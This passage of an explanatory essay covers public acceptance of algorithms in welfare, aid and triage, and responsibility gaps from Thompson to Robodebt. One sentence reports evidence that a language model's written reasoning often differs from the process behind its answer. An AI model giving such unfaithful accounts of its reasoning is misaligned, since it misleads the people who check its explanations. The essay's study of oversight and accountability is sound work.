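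In the same survey, 72.7% of participants disagreed that AI would make them less likely to donate their organs, but 10.5% agreed. If those who agreed acted on their answer, the loss of donated organs could lead to more deaths than better matching would prevent, even with broad tolerance of AI. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many of them would have donated anyway.

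When a survey doesn't describe performance, participants rely on their own assumptions. Rolison and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible it was that staff and programs had certain qualities. Programs scored higher than staff for avoiding bias (4.17 against 3.58) and errors (3.86 against 3.54), but far lower for compassion (1.95 against 4.00). People will probably support software more when a question makes them think about errors than when it makes them think about compassion.

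But good performance doesn't always persuade people. Rolison and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Longoni and others in which participants preferred a physician's assessment even when they knew a program did as well or better. Participants worried that a program would overlook what was unique about them, and they objected less when the decision concerned an average person. Managing a waiting list for strangers is more like deciding for an average person, which may be why better performance changed people's minds there. The worry about uniqueness is reasonable in a case like the invented hospital one, because TriageGO doesn't use the nurse's notes.

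Mentioning bias can raise or lower support for AI. Support rose in the 2022 experiments, which described humans as biased. Johnson and Zhang told parents that the algorithm was biased against disadvantaged students, and most of those who had rated it as fairer then opposed using it. Opposition was strongest among those with low incomes or less education, whose children stood to lose most. A government could probably get the survey result it wanted by choosing whether to mention human or algorithmic bias.

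The effect of higher stakes is less clear. In *Resource Allocation by Algorithms*, people judged algorithms less harshly when the goods were essential, but participants in the liver survey found AI slightly less acceptable for allocating livers than for medicine in general. Whether the decision requires a moral trade-off may matter more. *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) found that people expect algorithms, more than humans, to maximise some measured outcome, and that they object to this approach when a decision has a moral side.

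This could be a particular problem for crisis triage. A hospital can program software to treat the worst-off first, but patients may still assume that it is designed to save the most lives. Some of the opposition might then come from this misunderstanding, which the hospital could address by stating what the software is designed to do.

In surveys described on The Living Library, a website that collects research on governance, at least a third of participants clearly preferred either a human or an algorithm, and brief information didn't change their preference. Many of the others responded to a short account of the data an algorithm relied on. The surveys found no persistent demographic differences, except that men liked algorithms more than women did.

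### Faster decisions and wrongful refusals

In most of these studies, the participants had no particular reason to expect a decision about themselves. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, compared people receiving benefits with people who weren't, in three studies with 3,249 participants in the US and UK.

In the first two studies, participants read about an AI program that processed benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly refused more people. In one scenario, the AI gave a decision a week sooner but with 5% more wrongful refusals. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the third study, they chose between two AI programs. In each study, some participants answered for themselves and others as if they were in the other group.

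| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Normal waiting time | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Extra wrongful refusals people would accept | 2.4 percentage points per week saved | 5 percentage points per week saved | 0.2 percentage points per 1% of waiting time saved |
| How claimants differed | 5.9 points less favourable to AI | 5.7 points less favourable to AI | Gave speed about half as much weight |
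| How non-claimants misjudged them | Overestimated support for AI by 6.4 points | Overestimated support for AI by 4.2 points | Overestimated the importance of both speed and accuracy |

The two US results agree closely. In the third study, a week was 12.5% of the waiting time, so people would have accepted about 2.5 percentage points more wrongful refusals if everyone got an answer a week sooner. Among 1,000 families entitled to help, about 25 more would be turned away.

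The true number may be lower, because a phrase such as "10% more wrongful refusals" is ambiguous. The third study set the public servants' wrongful refusal rate at 30%, or 300 of the 1,000 families, so a 10% increase could mean 330 refusals or 400. Dong and colleagues report their results in percentage points, which corresponds to 400, but some participants may have had 330 in mind.

Claimants were less favourable to AI than non-claimants at every combination of speed and accuracy in the first two studies. The average gap was only about 6 points out of 100, so the two groups' views overlapped heavily. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a Max Planck Society press release on the research, refers to a "fundamental rejection" of AI among those affected, which is too strong for a gap of that size. But the gap appeared in both countries, and a government that relied on the overall average would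 mostly be following the views of people who don't need the benefit.

The third study suggests that the two groups give fairly similar weight to accuracy, but that claimants care much less about speed. This is surprising, because claimants are the ones who have to wait. Dong and colleagues think claimants may have other concerns that outsiders fail to recognise. The survey didn't identify these concerns, though claimants might reasonably worry about being accused of fraud or having nobody to talk to.

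Non-claimants in the UK overestimated claimants' support for AI even when participants earned £0.03 for each guess within 5 points of the other group's average. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were nearly right. Having claimed another benefit in the past, knowing a current claimant or expecting to claim soon made no detectable difference. This suggests that charity staff who represent food recipients, as they did in Pittsburgh, may misjudge recipients' views.

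Participants in the UK study also said whether replacing public servants with the AI would change their trust in the government. The less they wanted the AI to decide, the more trust they expected to lose (r = 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for non-claimants, where 1 is a perfect correlation). These figures probably exaggerate the connection, since participants answered both questions about the same card. Participants also may not be good at predicting how their trust would change.

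### Appeals, explanations and the power to override

In the UK study, Dong and colleagues tested whether a right of appeal would make AI more acceptable. They told some participants that claimants could appeal to public servants if they were unhappy with the AI's decision. These participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on whether they wanted the AI to decide. The estimate was close to zero, and its confidence interval was narrow enough to make a large effect unlikely. The Max Planck Society says that the right of appeal slightly increased trust.

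An appeal may do little for acceptance because it can't undo the harm done while people wait. A family that wins after two months has still gone two months without money. Participants in the experiment were also told only that an appeal was possible, not how long it would take or how often claimants won. WFP's evaluators found that complaint channels rarely worked as appeals, so a sceptical refugee would have good reason to ignore the promise of one. A quick appeal with a record of success might do more for trust, and there are also other reasons to offer appeals.

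People say they want a human to make the final decision. In the liver survey, 87.2% of participants agreed that a transplant committee should be able to override the AI. But they didn't have to give anything up by agreeing, and the survey didn't compare acceptance of AI with and without an override. It shows widespread demand for human control, but not how much trust that control would create or whether a reviewer would catch the AI's mistakes.

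The same participants divided 100 points by importance among five qualities of a decision-maker. Accuracy got the most, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. They seemed willing to accept a system that was harder to understand if it made better decisions.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed that trade-off by asking 150 Americans to choose among three imaginary AI systems that were equally accurate. One couldn't explain its reasoning, one explained reasoning that could seem foreign to people, and one reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person and explained its reasoning. A clear majority chose the humanlike system for five of the 16 kinds of decision, including medical allocation and bail.

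In a survey about kidney allocation and self-driving cars, over half of the participants considered truthful, easily understood explanations essential or very desirable. When two systems were both easy to understand, participants ranked one that reasoned like a human but couldn't be adjusted above one that could be adjusted but reasoned in an unfamiliar way. The survey's wording favored the humanlike system, since few people would prefer unfamiliar reasoning to that of a thoughtful and informed person. The survey is therefore better evidence that people want explanations than that they want software to think like them.

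Together, the two surveys suggest that people value accuracy more than explanations but want both. This fits the importance of perceived opacity in *Resource Allocation by Algorithms*. People who don't know how well an algorithm works may suspect the worst if they find it opaque.

Some explanations seem to reduce resistance. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues cite a study by Longoni and colleagues in which people were less averse to medical AI after learning how it takes individual circumstances into account. In the surveys on The Living Library, a short description of the data had a similar effect. An aid agency could provide both kinds of explanation cheaply, for example by telling a family which traits count and which records it used.

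An explanation can also increase trust even if it is inaccurate or misunderstood. Keswani and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 1% of methods for explaining AI have been tested for whether people understand them, and that even experts often misunderstand the results. They also cite evidence that the reasoning a language model writes out often differs from the process that produced its answer. A patient might still find such an explanation convincing, so a hospital that judged its explanations only by patients' trust could miss the problem.

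### Medics and software that decides as they would

Clinicians also have to decide whether to trust software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment on decisions that experts disagree about and that may have no right answer. After an explosion, for instance, a medic may have to choose between treating the wounded and searching for others. Researchers in the programme measure how a particular medic makes such choices and then set an AI system to decide the same way.

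*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of medical triage scenarios, each with several possible answers. The researchers labelled each answer as showing a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. They then gave a language model a target level and checked whether it picked the matching answer. The correct answer to a scenario therefore depends on the target level.

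McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, then studied whether medical staff trust a system more when it decides as they do. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, of whom 52 were combat medics, and report results for 64. The participants first completed an assessment of four attributes:

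- how far they favour patients who aren't to blame for the situation
- how far they favour patients from their own unit
- how much weight they give to their own safety
- whether they tend to search for more patients or stay with the ones they have

Each participant then saw decisions from several AI systems, including one that closely matched their own choices, one that differed sharply from them and a baseline that the researchers had not adjusted. Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

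When participants had to choose which system to delegate to, those McVay and colleagues call "delegators" picked the matched system over the baseline 85% of the time. This is compatible with the low correlation, because a slight but consistent preference can decide a choice between two options. But if "delegators" excludes participants who didn't want to delegate at all, the 85% figure overstates how attractive the matched system would be to medics in general.

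None of these figures measures whether the systems made good decisions. Suppose a medic who always puts members of their own unit first has to choose between a soldier from that unit with a broken leg and a soldier from another unit who is bleeding heavily. A system perfectly matched to the medic would also put the broken leg first. The medic may trust the system more for agreeing, even though the other soldier bleeds to death. The programme concentrates on harder dilemmas than this, but the system would score highly for resemblance in either case.

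The same problem could occur in a civilian hospital. A nurse could come to trust software that copied their habits, and would be unlikely to notice it repeating their mistakes because its recommendations would look right. Keswani and colleagues describe a related finding that dermatologists trusted a system for diagnosing skin cancer more when its explanations overlapped with their own.

Resemblance can still be useful when a decision has no right answer. A medic who hands a decision to the system may want it to follow their ethical priorities, and a commander may want to know what those priorities are. But the wounded are also affected by those priorities, and the experiment measured only the medics' trust.

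### Whom people blame

People may be less angry when an algorithm causes harm than when a person does the same thing. Rolison and colleagues cite experiments in which participants felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a human, because they attributed prejudiced motives to the human. They also cite research in which people were less likely to see a decision as biased if an algorithm had made it, even when it produced the same racial or gender disparity.

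A family that wrongly loses its food aid is just as hungry whether or not prejudice motivated the decision. Weaker outrage may reduce the pressure on anyone to correct the mistake, and it gives an organisation a reason to say the algorithm made the decision.

Even when people feel less outrage at an algorithm's mistake, they may still lose trust in it. Several earlier experiments, including work by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, found that people rely less on an algorithm after it makes a mistake. People can stop using a system because it is unreliable without thinking that it did anything morally wrong. Keswani and colleagues cite a study by Phillips and Malle in which people were more willing to forgive an AI's errors if they believed that ethically sound principles guided it.

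In December 2020, Stanford Hospital used an algorithm to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The algorithm was a points formula that people had written, with no machine learning. Only seven of 1,300 doctors who saw COVID-19 patients qualified, according to OneZero's *Black Box Algorithms Shouldn't Decide Who Gets a Vaccine*, an opinion piece from a campaign group. The hospital blamed "the complex algorithm", but staff protested at the hospital anyway.

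The protesters were unusually well placed to reject that excuse because they were doctors, worked for the organisation that had made the decision, and could see which colleagues had been chosen ahead of them. A refugee who gets a text message has none of these advantages. People without them can still hold someone responsible instead of blaming the registry, as the Kenyans living near Kakuma did when they blamed Donald Trump and UN agencies for the ration cuts.

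The hypothetical hospital case is harder because a nurse accepted the software's recommendation. A patient might blame the nurse for not questioning it, the hospital for buying the software or the company for selling it. Research that compares a lone human with a lone algorithm can't show how people would divide the blame. Their judgements could have practical consequences. RAND, a US research organisation, points out in its study of algorithmic employment decisions that judges and jurors may bring the same moral intuitions to court, and that people who don't see an algorithm's decision as unfair may never bring a case.

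### From survey answers to real decisions

Nearly all of these experiments used vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary situations. Vignettes let researchers change one detail at a time, so they are good for finding out what can influence an opinion. They are much less reliable for predicting how many people would accept a real system.

One problem is that vignettes tell participants things that people in real life don't know. Dong's participants read exactly how many extra wrongful refusals the AI would cause, and they made 20 or 36 judgements in a row, which draws attention to whatever changes from one vignette to the next. By contrast, the woman in the hospital case might never learn that software had recommended level 3. Her trust in the hospital would then depend on the nurse, the wait and the outcome.

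The participants in these studies also differ greatly from the people most affected when AI allocates emergency care and food aid. Dong, Rolison and the liver researchers all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its users have internet access and time to spare. British benefit claimants are closer to refugees in Kakuma than typical survey participants are, but they can usually vote, complain to a member of parliament and find other help. Dong's first two studies also took place before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and many more people have used AI since then, but the gap between claimants and non-claimants persisted in the December 2024 study.

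Field experiments avoid some of these problems because they test how people react to real instructions. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2020), workers in an Alibaba warehouse got their lists of items to collect from either a computer terminal or a human manager. Those who used the terminal considered their lists fairer and worked almost 20% more efficiently. But a list of items to collect is a routine assignment, with less at stake for the worker than a decision about food aid has for the person who needs it.

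The evidence from people with something to lose is less clear. Amsterdam tested a program called Smart Check, which scored welfare applications for risk and sent high-scoring ones to staff for investigation. According to the Max Planck Society, it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to object. The city suspended the program in 2025 after criticism from advocacy groups, lawyers and researchers. This shows that such a system can lose political support, but most of the critics were not applicants.

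WFP's evaluators spoke to people in affected communities, but they often didn't know how WFP chose households, so their trust or distrust is hard to interpret as a judgement of the method. Behaviour may be a better guide than opinions in such places. Dong and colleagues warn that people who distrust a welfare system may not apply for benefits, for fear of a false accusation of fraud. In Kakuma, fear similarly kept many families out of the assessment. A survey of recipients could easily miss such families, because people who won't give their details to an aid agency may not answer a researcher's questions either.

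## Why no one can be named as responsible

The woman in the invented hospital case waited two hours with a torn aorta. If she asks who was responsible, the hospital may be unable to name anyone, for one of three reasons.

Several people may each have contributed to the outcome. For example, a clerk might have failed to link the patient's records, a committee might have set the cut-off too high, and a manager might have left the night shift short of nurses. Or one person may have made a decision that the institution conceals or has forgotten. The head of department might have raised the cut-off from 2.5% to 4% to shorten the queue and kept no minutes. Or the outcome may have been one that nobody could have predicted or controlled.

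In all three situations, the woman may hear that "the system" put her at level 3. An investigator can uncover a hidden decision or divide blame among the many people who contributed, but if no one could have foreseen the outcome, no investigation will find anyone to blame. Philosophers often discuss all three as "responsibility gaps". *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept defective and splits it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which roughly separates problems of knowledge from problems of control.

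### Many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that officials are personally responsible more often than the two usual approaches suggest, though people often cite him as if he had shown that nobody is. One approach blames whoever is at the top and the other blames the whole organisation, and he rejected both because they ignore what each person did.

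Thompson holds a person responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he examines the excuses that people in organisations use to escape responsibility.

One excuse is that the outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose linking the woman's records would have raised her estimated risk from 3% to 3.5%, and one committee member had proposed a cut-off of 3.2%.

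| | Cut-off of 4% | Cut-off of 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Records missing (risk 3%) | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Records linked (risk 3.5%) | Level 3 | Level 2 |

The clerk can truthfully say that linking the records would have made no difference, because the estimate would have been 3.5%, still below the 4% cut-off. The committee can truthfully say the same about lowering the cut-off to 3.2%, because the software's estimate was 3%. If both excuses work, nobody caused the wait. Thompson avoids this result by also counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient act. Both acts count as causes on this test, because the clerk's mistake would have decided the woman's level if the cut-off had been 3.2%, and the committee's choice would have decided it if the records had been complete.

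Ignorance is an excuse only if it isn't negligent. The head of department couldn't have known that a particular clerk would miss a particular file, but Thompson thinks the head is still responsible if a competent official should have expected mistakes of that kind. Compulsion is rarely an excuse. A manager who claims to have had no choice about staffing usually had several bad options, and can still be asked why they picked that one.

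Describing the outcome precisely also helps investigators find who is responsible. Many people contributed in small ways to the woman's wait, but a single committee may have approved the cut-off without an estimate of how many emergencies it would miss.

Thompson accepts that this method has a limit. The clerk may deserve a reprimand and the committee severe criticism, but their faults, even added together, can seem minor compared with the harm that followed. He therefore suggests making particular people responsible for the design of the organisation. If the desk often fails to link records and the person in charge of fixing such weaknesses does nothing, that person will be responsible for the next failure.

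### "Bugs" and scapegoats

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). On her account, which resembles Thompson's, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through faulty action, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, reconsiders these barriers for machine learning.

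The first barrier to naming someone responsible is the problem of "many hands", meaning that many people contribute to one system. Several teams write a program, which depends on other companies' software and on hardware that may be faulty. With machine learning, people also choose the data, the prediction target and the measure of success, and they often start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. In the hospital case, the supplier may not know who built every part of its product. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think tracing the harms such systems cause is a solvable technical problem.

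The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because every statistical model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a program that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can avoid blame however well it performs. If it performs as promised, they can say they expected some mistakes, and if it performs much worse, they can call that a bug.

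A triage supplier could make the same argument. In the three US departments that introduced TriageGO, nurses still gave about one in six critically ill patients a lower priority, so the supplier could say that the woman was one of the expected misses. That may be true, but the number of misses depends partly on a cut-off that people chose. Those people can be asked why they accepted that number, even if nobody could have picked out the woman in advance.

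Nissenbaum's third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. She compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because both can cause harm but neither can intend it. If the hospital tells the woman that the software chose level 3, it has not told her who is responsible for that choice. The last barrier, ownership without liability, arises when companies keep the rights to their software but use the terms of sale to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

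Blaming the computer can hide an ordinary choice that someone made, and calling an error a bug can make a foreseeable outcome look unforeseeable. An investigator who hears either explanation still has to find out whether someone made a choice or could have foreseen the outcome.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Thompson and Nissenbaum thought that responsible people usually exist but are hard to find. Andreas Matthias made a more radical claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is that for some harms there is nobody to find. His argument runs as follows:

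1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. An ordinary machine behaves as its manual describes, so its operator answers for normal use and its manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
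4. Society can't realistically do without such machines.

People will therefore be blamed either unjustly or not at all. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer built the lift correctly, but the lift has since adapted to the building by trial and error, which inevitably produces some mistakes.

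Matthias's medical example fits his argument less well. A program looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, so nobody can check each result. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame them for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. But the programmers chose that balance of errors deliberately, and somebody else chose to use the program knowing about it. These people may have chosen well, but they can still be asked to defend their choices.

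The third step doesn't hold in the hospital case. TriageGO's random forest doesn't change between retrainings. Nobody could have predicted that this particular woman would be under-triaged, but the hospital could have estimated how many patients like her the software would miss.

Matthias anticipates and rejects this reply in a footnote, saying that statistics about a machine's overall performance don't settle who is responsible for a particular error. Thompson's standard is more convincing here. If a hospital left one nurse in charge of 40 patients, nobody would accept the excuse that it couldn't predict which of them would collapse unseen.

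The argument is stronger for software that keeps learning. Suppose the triage program updated itself every night. After a week in which hundreds of people came in with back pain from a harmless virus, it lowered the woman's estimated risk from 4.5% to 3%. No engineer chose or saw that change. But somebody chose a program that could change without review, and could have foreseen the danger.

A truly unforeseeable case would be a patient with a disease that medicine had not yet described. A nurse using a paper triage scale would probably miss it too, so the software would not have created the gap in responsibility.

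Newer systems could make failures harder to predict. Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn in *The accountability vacuum* about AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves and are already used in clinical settings, where people can't simply undo a wrong output. An agent that ordered tests, moved patients and sent messages could fail in many more ways than a program that recommends one of five triage levels.

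### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias considered only one kind of responsibility, deserving blame. They describe four kinds, each of which can be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The nurse, the clerk and the engineers all have reasonable excuses |
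| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The nurse can't tell the woman why she was put at level 3 |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to a forum | The hospital can't answer an inquiry because the supplier keeps the model secret |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job | The engineers raised average accuracy, and nobody checked how the program handled torn aortas |

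These gaps can occur separately. If the hospital kept good records and tested the software carefully, it could fully explain the woman's wait even though nobody deserved blame. Or a manager may clearly deserve blame for ignoring a warning, but the public never learns of it because the contract is confidential.

The gaps also have different causes, many of them older than AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a bureaucracy can create a gap even with software that doesn't learn. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from the officials who meet applicants to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whom the public can rarely question. They cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors for US welfare programmes who couldn't or wouldn't explain their systems' mistakes. The Indian families who lost their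 ration cards in Telangana likewise got no explanation from the company that ran the software.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that explainable AI would solve the problem. A few specialists might be able to explain an error months later, but that doesn't mean anyone could have prevented it. Blame also doesn't always require an explanation. A manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road is to blame for that choice, even if nobody can explain the car's software. By the same reasoning, a hospital that buys a triage program it can't understand is still responsible for what happens next.

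### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, or that it does any harm. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cope with new technology. People who hold someone responsible may want to judge that person's character, hear their reasons or impose a penalty. Even if nobody deserves a penalty for the woman's wait, the hospital's medical director can still explain why the hospital bought the software and what it will change.

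Kiener (2025) accepts that AI poses a serious challenge for responsibility but describes the challenge as "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible for the same harm. In the hospital case, the committee, the supplier and the manager might each be responsible, and the difficulty would be deciding what to ask of each.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges the pessimists to say exactly when a gap occurs and why it would matter.

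Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI may leave some harms with nobody to blame. Society tolerates this with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. They think society can treat AI the same way if its makers reduce the total risk, and the risk to each person, as far as the technology allows.

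Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some responsibility gaps. When every option wrongs somebody, handing the choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might well be grateful for a score to determine who gets it. But the score can give the doctor this relief without creating a gap, because the committee that designed it can answer for the choice, with more time to think and under less pressure.

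Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is mostly about words, because Königs could stop using the word "gap" and still ask what is so bad about a harm for which nobody is to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the more often people can legitimately avoid blame, the less reason they have to be careful, and the less likely victims are to be compensated. They also object that Simpson and Müller's standard leaves too much to engineers, who may honestly believe that a program is as safe as it can be even when patients would have paid for a safer one or done without it.

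The best reply to the sceptics is that somebody can always answer for deploying the software, as they say, but that answer may be of little use to the patient. If the hospital's results matched those of the three US departments, the medical director could tell the woman that nurses missed fewer critically ill patients once they had the software. That would be a good defence of buying it. But suppose the patients still missed were mainly women with unusual symptoms, and nobody had checked. The average would not show the risk she faced, and the director could not defend a risk that the hospital had never measured.

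The sceptics are mostly right that truly unforeseeable outcomes are rare with today's triage software. But their argument depends on someone having examined the risks before deployment and being available to answer questions afterwards. When a decision is hidden, people can't identify that person, and hiding a decision requires no advanced technology.

### Blaming the nearest worker or the procedure

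Institutions can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes one way this happens. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and the people who built it.

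In 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had reportedly been watching a video and bore some of the blame. But other people had designed a car that didn't brake in time and a job that required someone to watch the road for hours with almost nothing to do.

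The nurse in the hospital case is in a similar position. The nurse is the only person the woman met, and the hospital's log shows that the nurse accepted level 3. The log doesn't show how many other patients were waiting or whether the nurse knew that the software ignored free-text notes. The nurse is still partly to blame if the woman said that the pain was sudden and tearing and the nurse ignored her. Blame should reflect how much the nurse could have known and changed in those few minutes.

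In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", in which a rule or procedure determines the decision. The person who hears a complaint can't change the decision, and the complaint never reaches anyone who can. In one of his examples, the airline KLM destroyed more than 400 squirrels in a shredder at Amsterdam's airport in 1999 because they had arrived without the right papers. The staff had followed the procedure, and none of them had the job of asking whether it made sense in this case.

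The text message in the ration case works the same way, because it doesn't connect the family to the analysts who chose the cut-off or the clerk who could correct the record.

An accountability sink can be useful. A distribution worker who has no power to change the list can't sell places on it or be threatened into adding a name. It does harm when there is no other way for a mistake to reach someone with the authority to fix it.

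The same decision can also produce both kinds of misplaced blame. Officially, the choice came from the formula, but hungry people direct their anger at whoever is in front of them. Refugees burned down the distribution centre in Kalobeyei, for example, though its staff had not designed the categories.

### Stanford's vaccine list

Stanford's leaders blamed an algorithm for the hospital's December 2020 vaccine list, which left out nearly all its residents (doctors in specialist training). *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors* (Eileen Guo and Karen Hao, *MIT Technology Review*, 2020) examines a slide that shows the formula.

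Staff got points for age, with a bonus for anyone over 65 or under 25. They got more points if COVID-19 was common among employees in the same job or department, and if their job accounted for a large share of the hospital's tests. The remaining points were based on state guidelines. Nobody got points for treating patients with COVID-19.

Most residents were too old for one age bonus and far too young for the other. They also lost points because they moved between departments and had no fixed location to enter in the formula. Some senior staff who had been working from home scored higher.

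The outcome was foreseeable. Anyone with the slide could have calculated a typical 29-year-old resident's score by hand, and a trial run with a few typical employees would have revealed the problem before the hospital published the list.

Many people worked on the formula. One of the hospital's managers told protesters that ethicists and infectious disease experts had spent weeks on it. Each of them might have made a reasonable suggestion without seeing how the parts would combine. The missing location may have been a data entry issue that none of the experts knew about.

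But the most important step may have been a hidden decision. The chief residents wrote to the hospital's leaders that, as they understood it, someone had identified the error on the Tuesday and the hospital had decided not to revise the list before releasing it later that week. If they were right, a small number of people knew who would be left out and went ahead. Calling the result an algorithm's mistake drew attention away from that choice.

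Stanford apologised, took "complete responsibility" for errors in carrying out the plan and promised to vaccinate the residents soon. The statement didn't say who had decided to release the list. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether a person can close a responsibility gap simply by declaring that they take responsibility. Stanford's declaration came with a remedy that mattered a great deal to the residents. However, Thompson (2014) notes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for whoever made the mistake.

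### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Its central calculation was an average, and it used no machine learning. The scheme was also blamed on a computer, but an official inquiry later had the power to find out who had decided what.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. Suppose a student earned nothing while on benefits for 13 fortnights, then stopped claiming and earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The tax records show earnings of $26,000. Spreading that equally over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 each, so the student appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and the government demands repayment of a debt that doesn't exist.

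Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under the new scheme, recipients had to prove that the average was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply, the government could base the debt on the average. It wrongly pursued more than 430,000 people this way before it stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019.

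Averaging gives the right answer only if income is steady, and many people claim benefits because their income isn't, so the errors were foreseeable. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services also warned officials in 2014 that averaging income this way might not be lawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced the scheme's approval to particular people and documents, though from outside Robodebt had looked like a case of many hands. The scheme involved two departments, several ministers, and lawyers and contractors who each saw part of it. The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel witnesses to testify and departments to hand over documents.

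An early briefing had told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet said it wouldn't. The commission found that Morrison had failed to ask why the advice had changed, and had thereby allowed Cabinet to be misled. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison rejected the findings about his conduct.

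The commission also showed how an institution can avoid finding out whether it is acting lawfully. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version, so the scheme continued for another year without formal advice against it. Many people could say they had never seen a definite legal opinion only because others had chosen not to get one.

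Robodebt was therefore mainly a series of hidden decisions. They were easier to hide because many officials were involved, and each could assume that somebody else had checked the law. Thompson's test deals with that assumption fairly well. Under the test, a senior official needed only to recognise that a scheme based on annual averages would produce many false debts and that its legality was in doubt, not to foresee the student's false debt in particular.

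Inquiries don't always try to name anyone. Thompson gives the example of the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. The commission described a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", but didn't say who should have shared it. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have split the commission. Thompson thinks leaving out who was at fault made the report less useful, even for people with no interest in punishment, because nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person in it did wrong.

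The Australian commission took the opposite approach, though it used a sealed chapter to refer individuals for possible legal action. It reported eight years after the Cabinet approved the scheme. By then a court had declared one of the debts unlawful, the government had agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people, and several families had linked a relative's suicide to the demands for money.

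## What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

Before Robodebt, Australian staff usually investigated a mismatch in someone's income records before the government demanded money. The scheme removed that check, and an obvious remedy is to have a person review the software's output before the government acts on it. Many governments already have written policies that require this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for oversight that is "meaningful". The policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight they call for.

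### Five steps in 90 seconds

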